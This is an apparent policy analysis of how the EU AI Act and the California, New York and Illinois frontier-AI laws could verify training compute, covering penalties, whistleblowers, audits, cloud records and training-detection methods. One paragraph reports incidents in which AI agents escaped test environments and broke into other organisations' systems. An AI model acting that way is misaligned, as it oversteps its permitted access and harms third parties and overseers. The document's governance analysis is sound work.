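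A training total is also a limited measure of capability because it leaves out the compute that a model uses to answer users. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says this can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude for a widely used model. The threshold also becomes outdated as training compute grows. Ansari reports that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, and that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. The Commission can raise it under Article 51(3), but Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for doing so automatically. A higher threshold would at least take many borderline cases out of the system, which would remove much of the need for precise measurement.

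### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, require them to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and fine them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that evaluations can take place before a model's release. Under Article 101, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, which include the largest developers.

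If the Commission doubts a compute total, it can ask the provider for information to check it against. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a provider's technical documentation must cover the model's architecture, training data, computing resources and energy consumption. An official could calculate the total with both methods, compare the results with the energy consumption, and ask the provider to explain any difference. A developer that understated its compute would have to falsify several sets of figures consistently, although all of the figures would still come from the developer.

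None of the powers listed in the guidelines allows officials to enter a data centre. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU, whose chips may be on another continent. Signed counter readings would therefore be more useful to the Commission than to a national regulator that can send inspectors to the building, because a developer could send them from anywhere and the Commission could check the signatures in Brussels.

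Publicly reported enforcement has so far consisted of requests for information. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties. The office has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may be its best source on undeclared training, since they can describe a run that appears in no document.

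On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the Commission could open investigations. The questions she described were about outside testing, monitoring and the incidents, not training compute. Later that month, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

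The incidents have also raised a dispute about how far the Act applies before a model goes on sale. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which mentions no finding of infringement or penalty, reports that legal specialists doubt that the Act covers tests of unreleased models. A Commission official thought it can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. An undeclared training run does not visibly affect the market, so if the specialists are right, the Commission might struggle to demand records about a model that the developer says it will never release.

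## California, New York and Illinois: penalties, audits and protected employees

Three American states have passed laws for developers that train AI models with more than 10^26 operations. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Officials in all three states can seek fines, and they can learn of violations from employees and, in Illinois, from auditors. If the fines were large enough and these sources reliable enough, a compliance-minded developer would have little reason to cheat, and officials would not need evidence from its chips to verify compliance.

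### Which developers the laws cover

The three laws share most of their wording. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". As in the EU, the total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes, but the law lacks the European Commission's rules on recomputed activations, synthetic data and margins of error.

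California's law applies from the start of training if the developer "intends to use" enough compute. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) omits this phrase. It applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model, and defines such a model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could therefore argue that the Illinois act does not apply until its run crosses the threshold.

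Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined as those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The main penalties apply only to these developers. A well-funded start-up with few customers could train a model above the threshold and face only the lighter duties, with no civil penalty under SB 53 for ignoring those duties.

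According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm also notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in these states, so a developer's location makes little difference.

### What developers have to file

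None of the three laws requires a developer to report how much compute it used. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar details. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. They must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risks.

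Two other duties give officials some information about models that the public cannot use. Large developers must send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes injury. But an undeclared training run is not a critical safety incident, and the summaries cover only models that the developer has assessed.

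New York and Illinois come closer to licensing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and Illinois has the same rule. The developer gives its names, addresses, owners and contacts, and pays a share of the agency's costs. This is registration rather than licensing, because the Illinois act gives the agency no grounds for refusing a developer that files and pays.

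Both acts also require the statement to contain "all the information required by" the agency. Officials could perhaps use this phrase to add training compute to the form without a new law, although a developer might object that the legislature listed only names, owners and contacts. Even then, New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so a developer that trained and used a model only in Texas might not have to report it to New York.

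California has at least recognised the measurement problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. One factor it must consider is "external verifiability", meaning whether someone other than the developer can determine that a model or company is covered. The department could recommend a threshold based on chips owned or rented, which outsiders can check more easily than the number of operations performed in training.

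### What is in force

As of December 2026, only SB 53 was in force, having taken effect on 1 January 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. New York's amended act became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to BillTrack50. Illinois will require disclosure statements from the same date, but frameworks and audits only from 2028.

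| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Disclosure statement | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum main penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
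| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Employee protections in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Report of training compute | No | No | No |

California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first year. Outsiders have little way to tell whether officials received complaints, because the state exempts incident and employee reports from its public records law. The first annual summaries are due from January 2027.

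Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties in California and Illinois. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that these penalties cover failures to publish a required document, commission an audit or report an incident. In Illinois, a developer that fails to file its disclosure statement faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. An earlier version of California's SB 53 set the maximum penalty at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but legislators cut it to $1 million. Even $10 million would have been at most a tenth of the cost of a frontier training run.

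### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker laid out the basic calculation in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A compliance-minded developer will obey the law if:

probability of detection × penalty ≥ gain

A regulator may have several independent chances of detecting a violation. An employee might report it, an auditor might find it, or a chip's records might reveal it. The developer gets away with it only if all three fail, so the combined probability of detection is:

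1 − (1 − audit)(1 − whistleblower)(1 − hardware)

Suppose a developer would gain $300 million by hiding a training run, perhaps because it could release the model several months earlier. There is a 10% chance that an employee will report the run and a 5% chance that an auditor will find it. Without any help from the chips, the probability of detection is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

With a maximum fine of $1 million, the developer would cheat even if detection were certain, since it would pay $1 million and keep $299 million, so better chips would make no difference. A $500 million penalty would deter the developer if the probability of detection were 60%, which would require the hardware to catch about 53% of violations by itself. With a $1.8 billion penalty, a 16.7% probability of detection would be enough, and the hardware would need to catch only about 2.5% by itself.

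| Penalty | Total detection needed | Detection needed from hardware |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Impossible | Impossible |
| $500 million | 60% | 53% |
| $1 billion | 30% | 18% |
| $1.8 billion | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| $2.07 billion | 14.5% | None |

In this example, legislators could replace the chip mechanism by raising the penalty to about $2.07 billion. That is far above any state fine, but the European Union's maximum of 3% of annual turnover would be $1.8 billion for a company with $60 billion in sales. With penalties this large, a simple chip log that catches one violation in 40 would be enough. This fits Ansari's view that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence rather than absolute protection.

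### What the calculation leaves out

The combined formula is valid only if each source works independently, but audits and employee reports often depend on each other. An auditor may find a hidden run only because an employee said where to look. If auditors caught only the cases that employees would have reported anyway, the two together would detect 10% of violations instead of 14.5%, and with a $1.8 billion penalty the hardware would have to catch 7.4%. Hardware can also depend on employees, since even an accurate log adds little to the probability of detection if nobody reads it without a tip.

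Detection also does not always lead to the full penalty. The attorney general might settle for less or lose the case because the counting rules are unclear. If only half of detected violations led to the full $1.8 billion, the required probability of detection would double to 33.3%, and the hardware would have to catch 22% of violations. A $500 million penalty would no longer deter the developer. A clear definition of training compute might therefore help more than a better counter, because it makes detected violations easier to prove.

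Regulators are more likely to detect a violation over a longer period. If employees and auditors had the same independent chance of exposing the run in each of three years, the probability of detection would rise from 14.5% to 37.5%. With a $500 million penalty, the hardware would need to catch 36% of violations instead of 53%. This estimate is optimistic, because employees who kept quiet in the first year will probably keep quiet in the second, but it shows the value of records that survive for several years.

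The basic calculation also assumes that the developer keeps its $300 million after the court has fined it. If the court took away the gain as well, the condition would become:

probability of detection × (penalty + gain) ≥ gain

With a $500 million penalty, the required probability of detection would fall from 60% to 37.5%, and the hardware's share from 53% to 27%. With a $1.8 billion penalty, employees and auditors would be sufficient without the hardware. But an AI developer's gains are hard to take away. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data, starting with the photo app Everalbum in 2021. Such an order would remove the model but not what the engineers learned, the customers who signed up during the extra months, or smaller models that other teams had already trained on its output.

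Losing a licence could cost a developer more than the fine. A developer with $22 billion in annual sales would lose about $1.8 billion of revenue in a 30-day suspension, and some customers would not return. Unlike a fixed fine, the loss would also grow with the company. But regulators may hesitate to shut down a service that hospitals and government departments depend on, and a developer that expects this will take the threat less seriously. The penalty provisions in the three state laws do not include suspension.

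An executive's incentives can differ from the company's. Suppose an executive would gain $5 million in shares from hiding the run, and would consider prison and a ruined career as bad as losing $50 million. A 10% chance of conviction would be enough to deter them, even if the company faced only a trivial fine. The three laws penalize the developer but create no prison terms for executives. Even if they did, a prosecutor would have to show what each person knew. If only a third of detected cases ended in conviction, the 14.5% chance of detection would become a 4.8% chance of conviction, and the executive might take the risk.

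### How often insiders reveal fraud

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective and able to check a wide range of claims. Nobody has measured how often employees would report a hidden training run, so the closest evidence comes from corporate fraud.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. No single group dominated, which supports using several sources.

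These are shares of the frauds that came to light. To find the probability that an employee will reveal a fraud, we also need to know how many frauds stay hidden. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same researchers, estimates this using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, which exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. By comparing these companies with others, the paper estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. It puts the share of large listed companies committing fraud in a given year at 10%, with a range of 7% to 14%.

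If a third of frauds are detected and employees reveal 17% of those, employees reveal about 5.7% of all frauds. Auditors reveal about 3.3%. This estimate is rough because the two studies cover different samples, but it suggests that the 10% and 5% in the example are somewhat high. With a combined 9%, the hardware would need to catch about 8% of violations under the $1.8 billion penalty and 56% under the $500 million one. If all other sources together exposed a third of violations, as in the fraud study, the hardware would be unnecessary under the larger penalty and would need to catch 40% under the smaller one.

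These rates could be higher or lower for training compute than for accounting. A run on 32,000 chips involves many more people than a false accounting entry, but most of them would see an ordinary training job and not know what the company told the regulator. Only a few people might know that managers had recorded one run as two or left part of it out of the total. Outsiders also know little about a developer's compute, whereas investors and journalists, who expose many accounting frauds, can compare a company's profits with its cash and with its competitors' profits.

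Financial rewards appear to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and these rewards are often available, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds that surfaced, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

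The same study found that 82% of the employees who came forward under their own names were fired, left under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. None of the three state AI laws offers a reward to offset this risk. A reward set as a share of the fine would not help much, since 30% of a $1 million penalty is $300,000, and a senior engineer's shares may be worth many times that.

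OpenAI's exit agreements show how much employees can risk by speaking out. In 2024, the news site Vox reported that departing employees could lose their vested shares unless they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped the provision. That summer, whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements discouraged staff from contacting regulators. Neither case was about training compute, but both suggest that some insiders will speak out despite great personal risk and that contracts may have kept others from doing so.

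### Which employees the laws protect

SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Developers may not use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

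Covered employees in California have strong protections. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, they can sue over retaliation, obtain court orders and recover legal fees. In a dismissal case, for example, once the employee shows that their report probably contributed to the dismissal, the developer must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The people most likely to know about a hidden training run are the engineers who schedule jobs on the chips, the technicians who maintain them and the finance staff who pay for them. Many of them would fall outside this definition, though they could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. An earlier version of the bill included contractors,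 but they were removed, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

SB 53 does not require developers to report training runs, so an employee who discloses a secret run may not be disclosing a violation of the law. The employee would have to connect the run to something else, such as the company's failure to follow its safety framework. A duty to report compute would give the regulator compute figures and give employees a specific violation to report if a developer hid a run.

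Illinois copied the covered-employee rules and added its emergency management agency to the bodies that can receive reports. Its act expressly creates no private right to sue over violations but preserves the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's act has no section on employee protection, so staff there depend on general labour law.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group, including contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Office's reporting channel, which opened in November 2025, accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning the sender's identity. This is useful for reports about compute, because officials will usually need to ask which cluster the run used, when it started and who has the records.

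### What an auditor would look for

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes.

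The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act on frameworks and transparency reports. That section does not require a compute total or a list of training runs, so the auditor has no duty to look for a missing run. An auditor who examined how the company reviews models for extensive internal use might notice a model missing from the list, but this would probably happen in only a small share of cases. State officials would then see the report with the developer's permitted redactions.

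California legislators considered including an audit requirement in SB 53, which would have started in 2030 to give AI auditing firms time to grow, according to another California State Assembly committee analysis. They later dropped the requirement, but in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on third-party audits and assessments of AI, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

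One of the new laws regulates AI auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must set up a public register of them by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and may not retaliate against their own employees for whistleblowing. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version prohibits them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

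### Assurance levels and embedded evaluators

Whether an audit could replace evidence from chips depends on how much the auditor has to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) makes this explicit by proposing four AI Assurance Levels. They range from AAL-1, which involves audits of particular systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, which involves continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the developer. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

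An annual audit like the one in Illinois probably belongs near the bottom of this scale. The auditor reads documents, interviews staff and tests whether the company follows its procedures. The auditor could check a compute total against the company's own files, so a signed report from the chips would be useful but not essential.

Hardware attestation matters much more at the higher assurance levels. An auditor who must allow for deception cannot rely on job records from software the developer controls, because the developer's engineers could alter them. Attested firmware and a protected counter would give the auditor a count that those engineers could not easily change. A domestic regulator may not need AAL-4 if it only wants to classify a run as above or below 10^26 operations and can impose a large penalty.

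Some auditors may soon have more regular access. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company for months can see which projects occupy its largest clusters, hear about delays and ask why a model is missing from a list, much of which a yearly visitor would miss.

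If an embedded evaluator had a 30% chance of noticing the hidden run in the earlier example, the total chance of detection by people alone would rise from 14.5% to 40%. That would be enough to deter the company with a $1 billion penalty. With a $500 million penalty, the chance of detection needed from hardware would fall from 53% to 33%. The 30% is invented and assumes that the evaluator can see how the company allocates its chips. An evaluator with access only to finished models could test their safety thoroughly without learning anything about an undeclared run.

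The evaluator also needs to be able to report suspected violations to the regulator. The September promises were voluntary, and a company could withdraw access or restrict disclosure by contract. SB 53 bans contracts that silence covered employees, but this would not help an evaluator who works for another organisation. AB 1405 protects an auditor's staff from their own employer, but not from the developer. A licensing law could solve this by requiring developers to give evaluators access and requiring evaluators to report suspected violations directly to the state.

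### What a court can compel

An employee's tip is rarely enough evidence for a penalty, but it can lead to better evidence. Once the attorney general sues, the state can use ordinary civil procedure to demand documents, inspect premises and question witnesses under oath. California's attorney general can also subpoena records before suing, under general investigative powers that predate SB 53. Invoices, job records, internal messages and model designs would usually be enough to estimate the size of a run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly argues that physical access can often substitute for technical checks.

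These powers work best against a developer that has something to lose by defying a court. If it destroys records after learning of an investigation, a judge can impose sanctions or let the jury assume the records were damaging. Employees who lie under oath risk prosecution, so hiding a run would require several people to commit crimes for their employer's benefit.

Courts may be unable to obtain detailed logs, because software often overwrites them after a few weeks or months. A company that deletes them routinely, before it has reason to expect a case, will usually escape sanctions. California's SB 53 requires developers to keep the information they redact from published documents for five years. Illinois requires them to keep each audit report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years. Neither law requires them to keep the records needed to calculate training compute.

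A longer retention period would be the easiest improvement. The state could require developers to keep invoices, job records, training settings and utilisation measurements for five years, and could fine them for gaps without proving that a run exceeded the threshold. An employee who came forward three years later could then direct investigators to the records for the right cluster and month. If investigators suspected that someone had changed the utilisation figures, they could check them against signed counter readings from the chips, as long as the law gave them a right to those readings.

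## Cloud and data-centre records: what can be known without changing the chip

When a developer rents chips, the data-centre company records which machines the developer used and for how long, to bill for them. The developer cannot edit these records, and the data-centre company has no reason to understate the bill. A regulator could start collecting these records without any new hardware.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies help regulate AI roughly as banks help prevent money laundering. The cloud companies would keep records on their largest customers, compare what those customers declare with how they use the chips, and cut off any that break the rules. Ansari rates the record-keeping part as deployable today.

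### What a cloud company already knows

Heim and colleagues compiled a list of the available records from providers' privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers.

| Record | Does the provider have it? | What a regulator could learn | Could the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses and payment details | Yes | Who is responsible | Yes, with false details |
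| Chip types, chip numbers and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Which chips worked together, and roughly how hard | Yes, probably at a cost in performance |
| Utilisation of each chip | Some providers do | Compute actually used | Yes, probably at a cost in performance |
| Code, training data and settings | No | What the job was for | Not applicable |

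Utilisation is the figure the regulator most needs, but providers may not have it. When a customer rents "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which it installs all the software, the provider still controls the network but may have to rely on the customer for readings from the chips. The standard utilisation reading on NVIDIA chips is also misleading for this purpose, because it measures the share of time the chip was running something, not how close it came to its peak speed. It can read 100% while the chip does a third of the arithmetic it is capable of.

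### From an invoice to an upper bound

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for 120 days. The regulator first gathers every account that the developer controls, including those of its subsidiaries, and adds up the chip-hours:

20,000 × 120 × 24 = 57.6 million chip-hours, or 2.07 × 10^11 chip-seconds

Multiplying by the chip's peak speed gives a ceiling of 2.07 × 10^26 FLOP in BF16, or 4.15 × 10^26 in the faster FP8 format. The developer cannot have exceeded the FP8 figure on these chips, whatever software it ran. No single run can use more compute than all the jobs together, so the ceiling also applies to each run, even if the provider doesn't know what the jobs were.

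The regulator then replaces peak speed with a realistic one. At 40% utilisation in BF16, the total falls to 8.3 × 10^25, below the American states' threshold of 10^26. At 50%, it is 1.04 × 10^26, just above the threshold. If the provider has measured the chips' actual speed, the regulator can use that instead of assuming a utilisation rate. Heim and colleagues call these the "theoretical" and "empirical" compute budgets.

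Network records can narrow the estimate further. If 8,000 of the chips were in a separate cluster with no fast link to the rest, they probably did not take part in the same run at the same time. But a developer can train on one cluster, copy the weights to another and continue there, so the regulator should check for large data transfers before leaving any chips out. Providers already meter data going into and out of their clusters.

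A customer's total compute use sets an upper limit on the size of its largest training run, but the limit is usually well above the actual size. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) estimates that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as training it, because engineers try things out and start again. A customer that used 2 × 10^26 operations in total may therefore have done no training run larger than 5 × 10^25.

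A generous bound is useful for ruling customers out. Anyone who used fewer than 13.9 million H100 chip-hours cannot have reached 10^26 FLOP, even at full speed in FP8. This rules out every customer with up to about 6,400 H100s for 90 days. On NVIDIA's Rubin chips, the equivalent cut-off at full NVFP4 speed is only 0.8 million chip-hours, or about five racks for 90 days, so providers would have to look more closely at many more customers. The bound also cannot clear the largest developers. A company that uses 100,000 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation performs 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, about 13 times the threshold, and could have used it for one reportable run, several, or none.

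Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. This looks too high, since about 38,000 would be enough at that utilisation. A regulator that used the larger figure to choose which customers to examine would miss some that could reach 10^26 operations with fewer chips.

### Checking customers before they reach the threshold

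Egan and Heim propose that providers run these calculations continuously. Their proposal is modelled on the "know your customer" rule in banking, which requires banks to establish who their customers are. A cloud provider would identify any customer seeking enough compute to pass the threshold, along with its directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). The provider would check those details against government registers and ask in general terms what the compute was for. It would then track the customer's chip-hours, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and end access at 100% if the checks were still incomplete.

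A customer with 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would trigger the 50% warning on day 45 and the 80% warning on day 72, which leaves the provider plenty of time. With 40,000 Rubin chips in FP8, the first warning would come after about two days and the second after a little over three. For clusters like that, the provider has to complete its checks before it gives the customer access to the chips. This should be manageable, because customers normally negotiate orders of this size with a sales team well in advance.

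The same checkpoint could enforce a licence. Heim and colleagues suggest that, before granting access, a provider could demand proof that the developer has notified the government or obtained its approval. The provider's records would show when the developer first used the chips, so the chips would not need a tamper-resistant clock.

Providers may not report reliably unless they face penalties. According to Egan and Heim, American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports increased sharply. Customers may object to reporting, although chip-hour totals reveal little about their work. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, notes that governments could also require providers to access and disclose data beyond usage and transaction records. A law limited to customer identities,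 chip types and hours would avoid most of the confidentiality problem.

### Telling training from other work

For a large developer, the regulator also has to know what the chips were doing. Providers cannot normally read a customer's code, so researchers have tried to infer the type of work from measurements such as power draw and memory use.

In an often-cited study, researchers trained classifiers on readings from more than 3,000 jobs on the MIT Supercloud, an academic cluster that used NVIDIA's 2017 V100 chips. The classifiers reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model architectures, which is a different task from deciding whether 30,000 chips are training a model or answering users. Nobody running the jobs had a reason to disguise them. Heim and colleagues add that the researchers ran most of the labelled jobs themselves, which probably made the software and datasets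 unusually uniform, and that such studies cover few types and sizes of hardware.

Even 95% accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider classifies 1,000 large jobs a year, of which ten are reportable training runs. If it misclassifies 5% of each kind, it would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs along with about 50 other jobs. The provider could ask the flagged customers for an explanation, but it could not reasonably report them all to the government as suspects.

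More recent tests come closer to the regulator's question. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip. Once a second, they took nine built-in readings, such as temperature, memory use and power draw. Their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. They also tried 20 types of disguise, including slowing the chips down, mixing training with inference and imitating cryptocurrency mining, and accuracy dropped considerably on the hardest cases. The largest machines they tested had eight chips. The readings come from the chip itself, so if the developer owns the hardware, the method works only if something prevents the developer from faking them.

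A power meter outside the chip avoids that weakness. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing into a single H200 ten million times a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. After they trained their detector on disguised jobs, it caught at least 99% of training under three of four new disguises. But a regulator would struggle to put such a probe on every chip in a data centre.

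One power meter for the whole building might be enough to detect training. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts, using a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

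The most effective disguise tested, greatly varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector caught at least 87% of runs. In small-scale experiments, the disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. If that held at full scale, hiding $100 million worth of training would cost at least another $93 million, which would deter many compliance-minded developers.

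Ansari noted in April 2026 that no published study had given false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The figures from Kimpson and colleagues begin to fill that gap, but they are based on modelled power traces rather than measurements from a working data centre. Other jobs with a regular cycle can also set off the detector, and it does not measure the size of a training run. For now, a positive result is better used to prompt questions to the developer than to justify a fine.

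### Developers that own their data centres

Many of the largest developers are their own cloud provider. Google, for example, trains its models in data centres it built for the purpose. It has plenty of records, but its own employees keep them, no independent company holds a second copy, and Google would benefit from changing them.

A cloud provider that is formally separate from a developer may not be very independent of it. Heim and colleagues point to OpenAI's ties with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon, and warn that a provider with a stake in a developer's success has a reason to help it file a false report. They suggest extra reporting, whistleblower schemes, inspections and perhaps licences for the providers.

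A regulator can still learn from the chip maker how many chips it delivered, from the utility how much electricity the site used, and from the builders how large the site is. These facts help establish what the data centre was capable of, but they don't show which workloads it ran.

### Runs split between sites and companies

Splitting a run between providers can hide its total size even when every provider is honest. Suppose a developer does half of a 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP run with one provider, copies the weights to another and finishes there. Each provider records 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would trigger a warning set at 50% of the threshold but not one set at 80%. If the run were split equally among three providers, each would record 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would trigger neither warning. Banks call this "structuring" when customers break up large deposits to stay under the reporting limit.

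Heim and colleagues expect structuring to be difficult because each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last. A developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below a threshold set just above the compute used for existing models. This argument works for a run of 10^27 FLOP but not for one of 1.2 × 10^26, and faster chips have weakened it since 2024. Half of a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would now fit on about 900 Rubin chips in FP8, and an order of that size is much easier to place without attracting attention.

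Providers could compare their customer lists, but Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict how competitors share information. They suggest official guidance, a legal exemption, or cryptographic methods that let companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. More simply, a national regulator could require every provider to report the chip-hours of large customers, then match the accounts by beneficial owner and add up the totals itself. It would still miss chip-hours bought from providers abroad, unless the law also made developers list every provider they use.

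Adding up totals does not show whether the separate pieces belonged to one run, but network records can help establish this within a single provider. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a method for recognising customers' training jobs from about a minute of network records, without access to their settings. Only chips in the same job exchange data, so the provider can group chips by tracing which ones communicate with each other. Traffic between chips inside one machine never reaches the network switches, but that matters little for a run that occupies thousands of machines.

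A training run is harder to detect when it is split between providers. In distributed training, each site trains on its own share of the data, and the sites periodically combine their updates. The less often they do this, the less traffic there is to notice. Sites under one owner can work together at very large scale, and Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023. Training over the ordinary internet started much smaller. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used chips on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1,700 times less than the 10^26 threshold. Later projects have trained larger models, but a frontier developer that wanted to spread out a run would more plausibly link a few big sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*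 recommends tracking chips in preference to data centres because several modest sites can act as one.

### Counting chips, electricity and buildings

A chip register would record every sale and transfer of advanced chips, so the regulator could compare the chips a developer declares with those its suppliers delivered. Few companies make these chips, and a purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars also appears in financial accounts, loan agreements and customs declarations. A register based only on NVIDIA's sales would miss chips that developers design for themselves, such as Google's TPUs, but the factories that make those chips could report them.

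The register would have to be accurate, though. If it missed 1,800 Rubin chips (25 racks), a developer could use them to complete an undeclared 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days. Missing 1,800 H100s would be much less serious, because the same run would take more than four years on them.

Electricity records are a good way to find an undeclared site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts continuously, so a 90-day run on 32,000 would use about 69 gigawatt-hours. A utility would notice such a customer, although the size of the load would not show that it was an AI data centre. A developer that generated its own power would need turbines, fuel and usually permits. The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity to report their energy use.

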